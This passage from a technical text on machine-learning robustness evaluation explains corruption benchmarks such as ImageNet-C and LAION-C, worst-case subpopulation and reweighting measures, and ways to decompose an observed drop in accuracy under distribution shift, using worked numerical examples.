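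An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one. The reversal also appears in models that weren't used in the search, but this only partly addresses the problem, because those models share the same training data and test images. Wrong labels could also produce the pattern, since a better model's predictions will differ from a wrong label more often. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that the examples most models get wrong have a correlation near zero, so general difficulty or noise isn't enough to explain the result. But in a task with only two answers, some X-rays in the subset could still be mislabelled. The preprint describes the upward line as "often" an artefact of mixing unlike examples, while the published abstract claims only that it can be one, which is easier to defend. To settle the matter for the X-rays, someone would have to collect new ones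 with the same lung conditions, have several radiologists label them, and check whether the better models still do worse.

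## Damaging test inputs by graded amounts

Newly collected test pictures differ from the old ones in many ways at once. For ImageNetV2, choosing different correctly labelled pictures was enough to change accuracy by about 14 points. A tester can avoid this problem by keeping the old pictures and damaging them. A program adds noise, blur, fog or compression to each picture at several strengths, and the model classifies every version. The tester then plots the error rate against the strength of the damage to get a severity curve.

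Every version of an image shows the same object and keeps the same correct answer. The mix of subjects, their difficulty and any labelling mistakes stay fixed along the curve, so a clear rise in error must come from the damage. Testers don't have to label anything new, and they can produce as much fog as the experiment needs. The same design works for other inputs, such as speech with added background chatter or prompts reworded by fixed rules.

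The design loses some realism because the program only changes pixels. On a real foggy day, drivers also switch on their headlights and fewer people cycle. And if a model's accuracy on undamaged pictures is already known, its accuracy on damaged ones adds little to predictions of how it will perform on newly collected pictures.

The damage must also leave the correct answer intact. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, leaves out the strongest level of damage because it often hides the object. We can learn nothing about a model from an error on such a picture.

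### ImageNet-C and its two scores

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage, or corruptions, to ImageNet's validation pictures: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, which makes 75 test conditions. All the pictures are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every other corruption is mixed with a little compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because a model could then score well without handling other kinds of damage any better.

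Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and B(s, c) the error rate of a baseline model, for which they chose AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ B(s, c),

where the sums run over the five levels. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Dividing by the baseline's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. The relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures:

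relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [B(s, c) − B(clean)].

Here is an invented case for one corruption.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 24% | 30% | 35% | 42% | 52% | 65% | 224 |
| Baseline's error | 43% | 60% | 68% | 76% | 85% | 91% | 380 |

The corruption error is 224/380, or 59%. Over the five levels, the damage adds 224 − 5 × 24 = 104 points to the model's error and 380 − 5 × 43 = 165 points to the baseline's, so the relative corruption error is 104/165, or 63%.

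The 59% matters to someone who has to classify damaged pictures, because it means the model makes 59 mistakes on them for every 100 the baseline makes. The 63% measures only the effect of the damage, which adds 63 mistakes to the model's total for every 100 it adds to the baseline's.

In the published results the two scores sometimes disagree about whether a network improved on AlexNet.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
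|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged pictures, but damage increases ResNet-50's errors slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks from AlexNet to ResNet had become more accurate while their robustness to corruption had barely changed.

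AlexNet's lower clean accuracy may explain part of that result. AlexNet could lose at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 could lose 76.1. If some damage made both networks fail on every picture, ResNet-50's relative corruption error would be 76.1/56.5, or 135%. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the differences among the later networks, though. DenseNet-121's was almost as high as ResNet-50's, and it did better on both scores.

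### What one average leaves out

Suppose a second model has the same clean error as the invented one but errors of 25, 25, 26, 50 and 98% at the five levels. These also add up to 224, so the two models get the same result on both scores. The first model gets steadily worse as severity rises, while the second loses almost no accuracy up to level 3 and fails almost completely at level 5. If 95% of a camera's pictures have level 1 damage and the rest have level 5, the second model is better, with about 29% errors against 32%. If half the pictures have each level of damage, the second model is much worse, with 61.5% errors against 47.5%.

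Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. Their benchmark doesn't have those frequencies, so its weights come partly from the baseline instead. The choice of baseline can change which model scores better, although they write that "any baseline will do". Suppose the baseline has error rates of 50% and 90% on two corruptions, model X has 30% and 80%, and model Y has 40% and 68%. Y has the lower plain average, 54% against 55%, but X has the lower mCE, 74% against 78%, because a point of error counts for more where the baseline did well. It helps to report the plain average too, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does. That paper also notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C pictures in slightly different ways, so scores from separate papers may not be comparable.

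The choice of corruptions also gives some kinds of robustness more weight in a benchmark's average. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one makes a model more robust to the other. According to *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), the ImageNet-C average follows robustness to blur more closely than robustness to brightness changes, although the formula counts each of the 15 corruptions once. The amount of overlap may depend on the model. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) computed all its overlap scores with one small network, ResNet-18, on 100 of ImageNet's classes.

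Severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. It used 42 kinds of damage at three levels, plus seven on-or-off changes such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 conditions in all. One of its two tests was MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. On MMBench, the strongest darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across nine models, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1.

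They therefore report several numbers beside the average. A severe failure is a condition that costs more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy, and a harmless condition costs at most one point. These are three of the nine models on MMBench:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest drop | Severe failures, all conditions | Harmless conditions, mildest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 points | 3.8% | 88.1% |
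| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 points | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 points | 9.8% | 64.3% |

Of the nine models, Molmo2-8B had both the largest share of mild conditions that did no harm and the largest single drop. The largest of 133 measured drops tends to be somewhat too high because of chance errors, but with 869 questions, chance can't explain drops of 30 points.

Some of the losses might be due to answer keys that became wrong when the pictures were changed. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 kinds of damage did at full strength, and Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are strongly biased towards the usual orientation of objects. But if a question asks which object is on top, turning the picture over changes the correct answer. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, can likewise change the correct answers to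 questions about colour.

A model can answer some questions without seeing the picture at all. Saxena and colleagues allow for this with a different relative score:

drop in accuracy / (accuracy with the clean picture − accuracy with no picture).

At a relative score of 100%, the damaged picture helps the model no more than having no picture. This score is unstable when the picture contributes little. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test, Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from having the picture, and its average relative score was −6.8%. This negative score reflects an accuracy gain of half a point on 532 questions, which is well within sampling error.

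The choice of questions also affects the average. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) pairs 849 questions with 19 corruptions at five levels, but deliberately favours questions sensitive to corruption. The set is useful for studying how answers change, such as whether a model keeps the same answer as the image deteriorates, but its average drop would overstate the loss on ordinary questions.

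A few fixed levels can also miss the severity at which performance collapses. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy falls visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise and from level 4 under shot noise, which is graininess caused by light arriving in separate particles. These levels show only roughly where the decline begins. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) instead draws severities at random from the whole range, uses an image-quality metric to measure how much each picture has visibly changed, and compares the networks with people. It reports weaknesses that earlier tests missed.

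### Predicting the drop before the test

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* tests whether 40 quantities computed from the original CIFAR-10 data can predict which of several trained models will lose the least accuracy on damaged pictures. Such predictions would save the work of testing every model on those pictures. The researchers trained three small image networks many times with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the counterpart of ImageNet-C, and on CIFAR-10-P, which consists of short sequences of slightly altered versions of each picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed such sequences to measure sensitivity by counting how often a model's answer flips between frames, but this study's main analysis uses accuracy on the frames.

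The researchers compared models that differed in only one training setting. A pair scores +1 if the model with the higher value of the measure also has the larger drop in accuracy, and −1 if the order is reversed. Ψ is the average score over pairs and settings. If there are no ties, Ψ = 0.2 means the measure puts 60% of pairs in the right order.

The table gives Ψ, averaged over the three networks, for three kinds of drop in accuracy. The ordinary drop is from training accuracy to accuracy on clean test pictures. The last column is the stricter target because it leaves out ordinary overfitting.

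| Measure | Ordinary drop | CIFAR-10-C, from training accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, from clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (rise in loss when the network's weights change slightly) | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Average mismatch between confidence and accuracy | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Input-gradient norm (response of the loss to small changes in pixels) | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
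| Negative entropy (how concentrated the predicted probabilities are) | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Path norm (a measure of the size of the weights) | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Sharper models tend to have larger drops on both clean and damaged pictures. The input-gradient norm is almost unrelated to the drop on clean pictures but is one of the better predictors of the drop on damaged ones, which makes sense because it measures sensitivity to pixels. Path norm is one of the better predictors of the drop on clean pictures but is useless for predicting the other drops.

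Under the stricter target, the score for sharpness falls by half, and sharpness orders only about 55% of pairs correctly. The score for the input-gradient norm falls much less. On CIFAR-10-P, the sharpness score falls from 0.29 to 0.16, while the score for the input-gradient norm stays at 0.22. Part of what sharpness predicted was evidently ordinary overfitting.

The three networks behind these averages gave very different results. In one of them, Network in Network, sharpness had a slightly negative Ψ for the ordinary drop, so even its otherwise stable sign doesn't hold for every network. For the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, measures of calibration, which compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, averaged 0.36 for that network but only 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two. Results also depended on which setting varied. In Network in Network, many measures ranked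 models no better than chance when the models differed in learning rate, but did better when they differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The researchers also used each measure to choose one model from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest drop from training accuracy. They scored each choice from 0 for the best model in the set to 1 for the worst. Random choice averaged 0.39, accuracy on held-out clean pictures 0.18, and sharpness and the input-gradient norm about 0.14. The uncertainty intervals for all but random choice overlap widely, so it isn't clear that the specialised measures improve on ordinary validation. The model with the smallest drop may also have low accuracy throughout, like model B in the opening section. The comparisons on CIFAR-10-P used only one kind of noise at one severity, so they are weak evidence about other small changes.

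### Whether the damage is still new

The networks in that benchmark learned only from CIFAR-10's own pictures, so the corruptions were largely new to them. Models trained on web pictures have already met such damage, so Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test them with distortions that should be rare on the web. There are six, each at five levels:

- a mosaic of other pictures;
- bent vertical lines;
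- digital glitches that displace parts of the picture;
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares;
- overlaid geometric shapes;
- small patches of other pictures, called stickers.

The model sorts each picture into one of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat or chair, and guessing gives about 6%.

The next table gives the accuracy of a large web-trained vision transformer on four of the distortions. The last column gives its accuracy at level 5 after further training on about 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions.

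| Distortion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 89.0% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 14.3% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Vertical lines | 79.9% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitches | 95.9% | 86.2% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Checkerboard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 56.6% | 92.5% |

The curves have different shapes. Accuracy on mosaics falls by half between levels 2 and 3, while the checkerboard barely lowers it before level 5. The last column shows that most of these pictures still contain enough information for a correct answer, even when the damage is at full strength.

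It also shows how much familiarity can raise a score. Accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose by 71 points, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. Similarly, Li and colleagues cite evidence that some methods of altering training pictures helped on ImageNet-C only because the alterations resembled the test corruptions.

It remains uncertain how new LAION-C itself is. Li and colleagues compared it with the LAION web collection using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in the average and spread of their learned features. The distance was about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their claim, but a comparison of whole collections can't rule out a few thousand similar pictures among hundreds of millions, and such pictures, including photo mosaics and glitch art, aren't hard to find online. They also treat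 the lower accuracy on LAION-C as a sign of newness. This is weaker evidence, because they set the strongest levels so that either people or a smaller vision transformer would do no better than guessing, so accuracy at those levels would be low whether or not the distortions were new.

LAION-C separates models that score similarly on clean pictures. The best network, EVA-G, scored 67.5% and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, compared with 89.8% and 81.2% on ordinary ImageNet. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The 19 people in the comparison saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and averaged 47.0%. The best human score, 55.2%, combines the best results of different people because each participant saw only two of the distortions.

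EVA-G scored 53.4% on stickers, against 35.7% for the best person, but part of that lead may come from using the background rather than from recognising damaged objects better. At the strongest level the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models identify the class from the background that remains visible.

ImageNet-C still ranks models in much the same order as LAION-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means they agreed on the order of about 83% of model pairs. But ImageNet-C scores are less useful for judging how well a web-trained model would perform on damage that is new to it.

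A model can score poorly on a kind of damage even if it was trained on pictures with that damage. Resized pictures are very common on the web, yet resampling and stretching caused the largest losses that Saxena and colleagues measured, up to 34 points. So a low score is not evidence that similar pictures were missing from the training data.

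## Computing the worst case within the data at hand

New photographs and added fog both give the tester inputs that the original test set lacked. Keeping the test set as it is and calculating how bad the average could get if the mix of cases changed takes less work. A hospital may see more old patients next year, or a bank more self-employed applicants. If the test data already include such people, the tester only has to give their results more weight. Yu and colleagues list this kind of robustness among the properties that researchers can assess without data from the new distribution.

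### Worst-group accuracy

In the simplest version, the tester measures accuracy in each named group and reports the lowest figure, called the worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on any mixture of these groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so no subpopulation shift among them can push accuracy below the lowest one.

A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 82% of people overall, but for only 72% in the racial group where it was least accurate.

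Small groups make the measure unreliable. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 people from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 69% on average. A tester could easily mistake that low score for a real weakness in one group.

The tester also has to know which groups to specify. For example, a model might have error rates of 5% for young women, 15% for young men, 15% for old women and 5% for old men. If the four groups are equally common, the error rate is 10% for women, men, the young and the old, so checking by sex and then by age would miss these differences. Testing each combination of sex and age would reveal them, but this becomes difficult with more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, so a test set of 10,000 cases would have fewer than ten per group on average.

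### Every subpopulation above a given size

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do without named groups. The tester picks a set of attributes Z, such as age, race and weight, and a minimum share α. A distribution Q of those attributes counts as a subpopulation if the whole population P is a mixture

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a ≥ α,

where Q′ describes everyone else. Let μ(z) be the model's expected loss on cases with attributes z. The worst-case subpopulation loss W(α) is the highest average of μ over all such Q.

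There are infinitely many subpopulations to consider, but the worst one is easy to describe. Sort the population by expected loss and take cases from the top until they make up a share α. The average loss among them is

W(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the loss at the point in that sorted list where a share t lies above. Investors know this tail average as conditional value-at-risk. For computation, an equivalent form needs only a search over one number η:

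W(α) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }.

Suppose the population consists of five equal groups with error rates of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 28%.

| Minimum share α | Groups in the worst subpopulation | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 28% |
| 40% | 28%, 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 28%, 10%, 6% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 28%, 10%, 6%, 4% | 12% |
| 100% | all | 10% |

If the user can accept 15% errors, the smallest safe share lies between 40 and 60%. The subpopulation then contains the two worst groups and part of the third:

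(0.2 × 28 + 0.2 × 10 + (α − 0.4) × 6) / α = 15,

which gives α = 5.2/9, or about 58%. Every subpopulation at least that large stays within the limit, as long as the chosen attributes define it. Li and colleagues call this number a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better. A model with 10% errors in every group would have a certified share of zero, since no subpopulation could break the limit. The 58% also covers any future population in which no group is more than 1/0.58, or 1.73, times as common as it is now. It promises nothing to the group with 28% errors.

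### Choosing the attributes and estimating the loss

The result depends heavily on Z. If Z contains nothing, every subpopulation has the average loss. If Z contains the whole input and the correct answer, each case is either right or wrong, so the worst 10% of cases for a model with 10% errors are all mistakes. With an error limit of 15%, the certified share is then 10/15, or 67%, for every model with that error rate, so the calculation adds no information beyond accuracy.

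Between these extremes, the tester has to estimate μ(z), because each test case supplies only one loss and often no two cases share the same attributes. Li and colleagues split the test data. On one part they train a second model to predict the first model's loss from Z. On the other part they use those predictions to select the worst share α, and then correct the result with the losses they observed:

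estimate = tail average of the predicted losses + average of (observed − predicted loss) over the selected cases.

The parts then swap roles, and the final figure is the average. The estimate is close to the observed average loss among the selected cases, so it comes out too low if the second model fails to select the worst ones. This risk is greatest at small shares. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, warn that flexible prediction methods may smooth over rare pockets of high loss. A certified share can therefore look better than it should.

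Li and colleagues first tried the measure on dosing for Warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten. Earlier work had found that plain linear regression predicted the dose as well on average as more complicated models. An average can't show whether the simple model predicts poorly for some patients, so they compared four models on 4,788 patients, with all recorded patient features as Z. They set α as low as 5%, roughly the share of the rarest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Even at 5%, linear regression did about as well as the other three models, but all four did badly on their worst 5% of patients (about 240 people). Their squared error there, measured on the square root of the dose, was up to six times the average, which corresponds to a typical error about 2.4 times as large.

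Their second test comes closer to checking whether the worst case predicts performance on later data. It used four models that sort satellite pictures into 62 kinds of land use and had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pictures from the training years. Li and colleagues computed W(α) from those earlier pictures only, using location, region, cloud cover and similar records as Z, and then looked at how the models did on pictures from 2016 to 2018. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer.

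| Model | Old pictures: accuracy, loss | New pictures: accuracy, loss | New pictures from Africa: accuracy, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 61%, 2.78 | 56%, 2.84 | 38%, 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61%, 2.78 | 53%, 3.50 | 33%, 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59%, 2.44 | 51%, 2.94 | 31%, 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61%, 2.75 | 53%, 3.55 | 31%, 5.61 |

The DenseNet with invariant training (a method meant to make a model rely on features that work everywhere) had the lowest average loss on the old pictures. CLIP had the lowest worst-case subpopulation loss, with a lead that grew as α shrank, and it also performed best on the new pictures. This is encouraging, but it is only one correct pick among four models, and CLIP had trained on far more pictures than the others. In Africa, CLIP's accuracy was only 5 points higher than the ordinary DenseNet's, while its loss was 2.33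 lower. Much of the difference in loss may be due to the DenseNet being more confident in its wrong answers. Someone who uses only the top answer would gain less from choosing CLIP than one would expect from the loss figures.

### Letting only some things change

A worst case over all subpopulations can be far too pessimistic when the user has a particular change in mind. Suppose a hospital wants to know what will happen if its doctors order a certain blood test more or less often. Half its patients are young and half old, and half of each age group get the test. The diagnostic model's error rates are:

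| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 2% | 6% |
| Old | 10% | 22% |

The average error rate is 10%. It rises to 16% in the worst half of the population, which is all the old patients, and to 22% in the worst quarter, which is the old patients who had the test. The overall rate would reach 22% only if every patient were old and tested, and a new testing policy doesn't change patients' ages. If the ages stay as they are, the worst case is that doctors test everybody. The error rate is then the average of 6% for young patients and 22% for old ones, or 14%.

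Subbaswamy and colleagues build this restriction into the calculation. The user names variables whose distribution must stay fixed and variables that may shift, and the method factors the data distribution as

P(fixed) × P(shifting | fixed) × P(rest | shifting, fixed).

Only the middle factor may change, so the method has to select the same share α of cases at every value of the fixed variables. For a real diagnostic model, an unrestricted worst case selected patients whose age distribution was very different from that of the hospital's patients overall. With the restriction, the age distribution stayed the same.

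The researchers tested the method on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The evaluation data came from 10,000 emergency patients at hospital A, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. Doctors at hospital B, which was in the same network and had a similar mix of patients, ordered it for 23%. The researchers held demographics and disease status fixed and let test orders shift. As α fell, the ordering rate in the worst subpopulation rose, reaching 23% when the subpopulation made up 39% of the data. The model was less accurate at hospital B than at A, and its accuracy at B roughly matched the estimated worst case for a subpopulation of that size.

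The calculation also suggested a reason for the lower accuracy. The association between being tested and having sepsis was weaker in smaller worst-case subpopulations, so the model should do worst at hospitals that test widely rather than testing only patients who look ill. However, accuracy fell only slightly even when the test was ordered twice as often, and the model remained more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score already in use, in every subpopulation the method selected.

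One second hospital is thin evidence, and accuracy is a poor measure for such a rare disease. Only 2.1% of the patients in the hospital's records had sepsis. Because disease status stays fixed, a program that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 98% of the time in any of these subpopulations, so accuracy could stay steady while a program missed many cases. The method also assumes that test results among patients with the same fixed variables would stay the same under the new policy. But if doctors now test only people who look ill, testing everyone would probably add patients with more normal results. The fixed variables therefore have to include whatever doctors use to decide whom to test, and demographics and disease status leave out most symptoms. Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind this estimator's confidence intervals is wrong because it mishandles the estimated cut-off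 between selected and unselected cases.

### The smallest shift that breaks a limit

Instead of fixing the size of the shift and computing the loss, the tester can fix the loss and look for the smallest shift that produces it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler proposed a measure of this kind in 2023, the s-value, for shifts that only change how often the existing cases occur. Blanchet and colleagues obtain the same kind of measure as a special case of their own. One way to express the size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which compares the new shares q with the old shares p and is zero if nothing has changed. The smallest divergence that raises the average loss to a limit r is

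max over h ≥ 0 of { h r − log E[exp(h × loss)] },

and the shift that achieves it multiplies each case's weight by a factor proportional to exp(h × loss).

For the five groups and the 15% limit, this gives a divergence of 0.12. Moving the entire population into the worst group would give a divergence of 1.61. The table compares the lowest-divergence shift that reaches the limit with the subpopulation behind the certified share. Both have an error rate of 15%.

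| Group's error rate | Original share | Worst 58% of the population | Smallest shift by divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0% | 12% |
| 4% | 20% | 0% | 14% |
| 6% | 20% | 31% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 35% | 18% |
| 28% | 20% | 35% | 41% |

The certified share limits how much more common any one group can become, so the worst subpopulation must include members of three groups. The divergence has no such cap, and the shift with the smallest divergence mainly doubles the share of the worst group. The more useful description depends on the change the user expects. The divergence also depends on the choice of attributes. If individual right and wrong answers can be reweighted, it drops to 0.012, the same value as for any other model with a 10% error rate.

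No reweighting can push the error rate above 28% in this example, because no group has a higher one. Blanchet and colleagues therefore let the test cases themselves move. In their measure, a case whose weight changes from 1 to w and whose input moves some distance costs

θ₁ × w × (distance)² + θ₂ × (w log w − w + 1),

and the weights must average 1. The stability of a model is the lowest average cost that brings its loss to the limit, so a higher value is better. An infinite θ₁ forbids movement and leaves only reweighting, while an infinite θ₂ forbids reweighting and leaves only movement.

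Blanchet and colleagues compared reweighting data points with moving them in a small example. They drew 200 points from two overlapping clouds, trained a simple classifier to separate them, and then changed the data to raise the classifier's loss from 0.1 to 0.5. Reweighting alone put most of the extra weight on a few points near the boundary between the classes. Movement alone pushed many points a long way. When they allowed both, with θ₁ and θ₂ at 0.4, many points moved moderately and no small group dominated.

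They then compared networks for the income task. Adversarial training, which trains on altered inputs, gave the most stable network when the measure penalized moving data points only lightly, and a method that gives more weight to high-loss examples did so when the measure penalized reweighting only lightly. Both networks were clearly more stable than one trained in the ordinary way. Each method did best on the kind of change it had trained against, which is good evidence that the measure works as intended but little evidence of which network would perform better on next year's applicants. The estimates varied more from sample to sample when only reweighting was possible.

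Moved cases are hypothetical, and the cost formula decides which ones count as close. If an input is a length, writing it in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its squared distance by 10,000, so the choice of units affects the result unless the tester rescales the inputs. The formula also puts an infinite cost on changing the answer, which amounts to assuming that the correct answer stays the same however far the input moves. That is reasonable for measurement errors and small amounts of noise, as it was for fog on a photograph. It is much less reasonable for a person whose recorded education moves from high school to a doctorate while the income stays the same.

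The formula can also allow only one input to change. In the income task, both models Blanchet and colleagues examined were especially sensitive to the entry that marks a person as American Indian. Adversarial training on that entry alone raised accuracy in the racial group with the lowest accuracy more than the alternatives did. The sensitivity score measures how the model responds when only that entry changes, so a tester still has to check the model's actual results for American Indian people to find out how well it serves them.

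### Splitting an observed drop into parts

When labelled data from the new distribution do exist, similar weights can help explain a drop in performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide it into three parts. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, with expected losses R_P(x) and R_Q(x) at input x. These two can only be compared where both distributions produce inputs, so they define a shared distribution S with density

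s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high where both p and q are high and zero where either is zero. The increase in loss is then the sum of

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of harder but familiar cases becoming more common;
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of a changed relation between input and answer;
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of cases that were rare or unseen in training.

An invented population with three types of case shows the arithmetic.

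| Type | Share in P | Share in Q | Share in S | Error in P | Error in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 40% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% | 26% |
| New | 0% | 20% | 0% | none | 48% |

The error rate is 8% under P and 22% under Q. On the shared distribution, it is 10% with the old error rates and 12% with the new ones. Of the 14-point rise, 2 points therefore come from harder familiar cases, 2 from the changed relation and 10 from rare or unseen cases.

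With real data, p and q are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell whether an input came from the training data or the new data. Each case then gets more weight the more it looks like a case from the other data set. A case has no weight in S if the classifier gives it zero probability of coming from the other data set.

In their main example, the researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, leaving out education. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Harder familiar cases accounted for 0.78 points of the drop, a changed relation between the inputs and employment for 6.29, and rare or unseen cases for 1.35, with standard errors of about 0.7, 1.0 and 0.7. People who were alike in the recorded inputs, such as age and sex, evidently had different chances of having a job in the two states. More data on unusual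 people would have helped little, but an input that explained the difference might help. When the researchers added education, the model reached 70% in Maryland. They had created the problem themselves by removing education, so this is more a check on the method than a discovery. It shows, however, that a "changed relation" can simply be a change in an input that nobody recorded.

The split also depends on how one describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues decomposed the drop in performance of two networks on satellite pictures, using each network's own learned features as the inputs. The second network was trained so that its features would look the same for old and new pictures.

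| Points of accuracy lost | Harder but familiar | Changed relation | Rare or unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Training to make the features match | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The method worked as designed, making the new pictures' features more similar to those of the training pictures. But pictures with matching features now had different correct answers more often, so the total loss was nearly the same.

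*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) instead divides a drop among several simultaneous changes, using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. Cai and colleagues object that this doesn't deal with inputs that only one of the distributions produces. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also assumes that the two distributions overlap. The three-part version needs some overlap too, and it can't explain a fall in worst-group accuracy because it works with average losses.

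### Cases that no weight can add

Cai and colleagues also trained the employment model on two samples with skewed age distributions, then tested it on the general population. One sample included only people aged 25 or under, while the other included older people but overrepresented that younger group.

| Training sample | Harder but familiar | Changed relation | Rare or unseen | Accuracy before and after the remedy |
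|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody over 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 66% to 73%, with new data from all ages |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 69% to 80%, with reweighted training data |

For the second sample, the largest part of the drop came from rare cases, yet giving more weight to the older people already in the data gained 11 points. The third term doesn't distinguish rare cases from absent ones, and only the rare ones can be given more weight.

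Someone who had only the first sample could have computed the worst-case loss for every mixture of teenagers and students, but no mixture would have contained a 40-year-old. The worst of those losses might exceed the real drop of 17 points, but it would still describe only young people. Subbaswamy and colleagues similarly point out that emergency-department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department. Moving the cases doesn't solve the problem either, because the measure of Blanchet and colleagues could turn a 20-year-old's record into a 40-year-old's but would leave the employment status unchanged.

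## Experiments that withhold a regime from training

To study how a model handles a regime missing from its training data, a tester can remove every example of that regime, train the model from scratch and then test it on the regime. Cai and colleagues, for example, removed people over 25. The test needs real cases from the regime, so this method can't test conditions that nobody has recorded.

A smaller training set can make a model worse whatever the tester removed. The tester therefore also trains a control on a set of the same size, keeping the regime and removing other data at random. If L is the loss on the regime,

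L(withheld) − L(full) = [L(control) − L(full)] + [L(withheld) − L(control)].

The first bracket is the effect of having less data, and the second is the effect of missing this regime in particular. Training starts from random weights, so networks with the same training data differ from run to run, and each version needs several runs.

The result applies to a training method rather than a finished product, because a forecasting service would normally train its model on every storm on record. The experiment shows how a model of that kind performs with one known gap in its training data, which is only indirect evidence of how it would perform with a different gap.

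### Forecasting the strongest cyclones without having seen any

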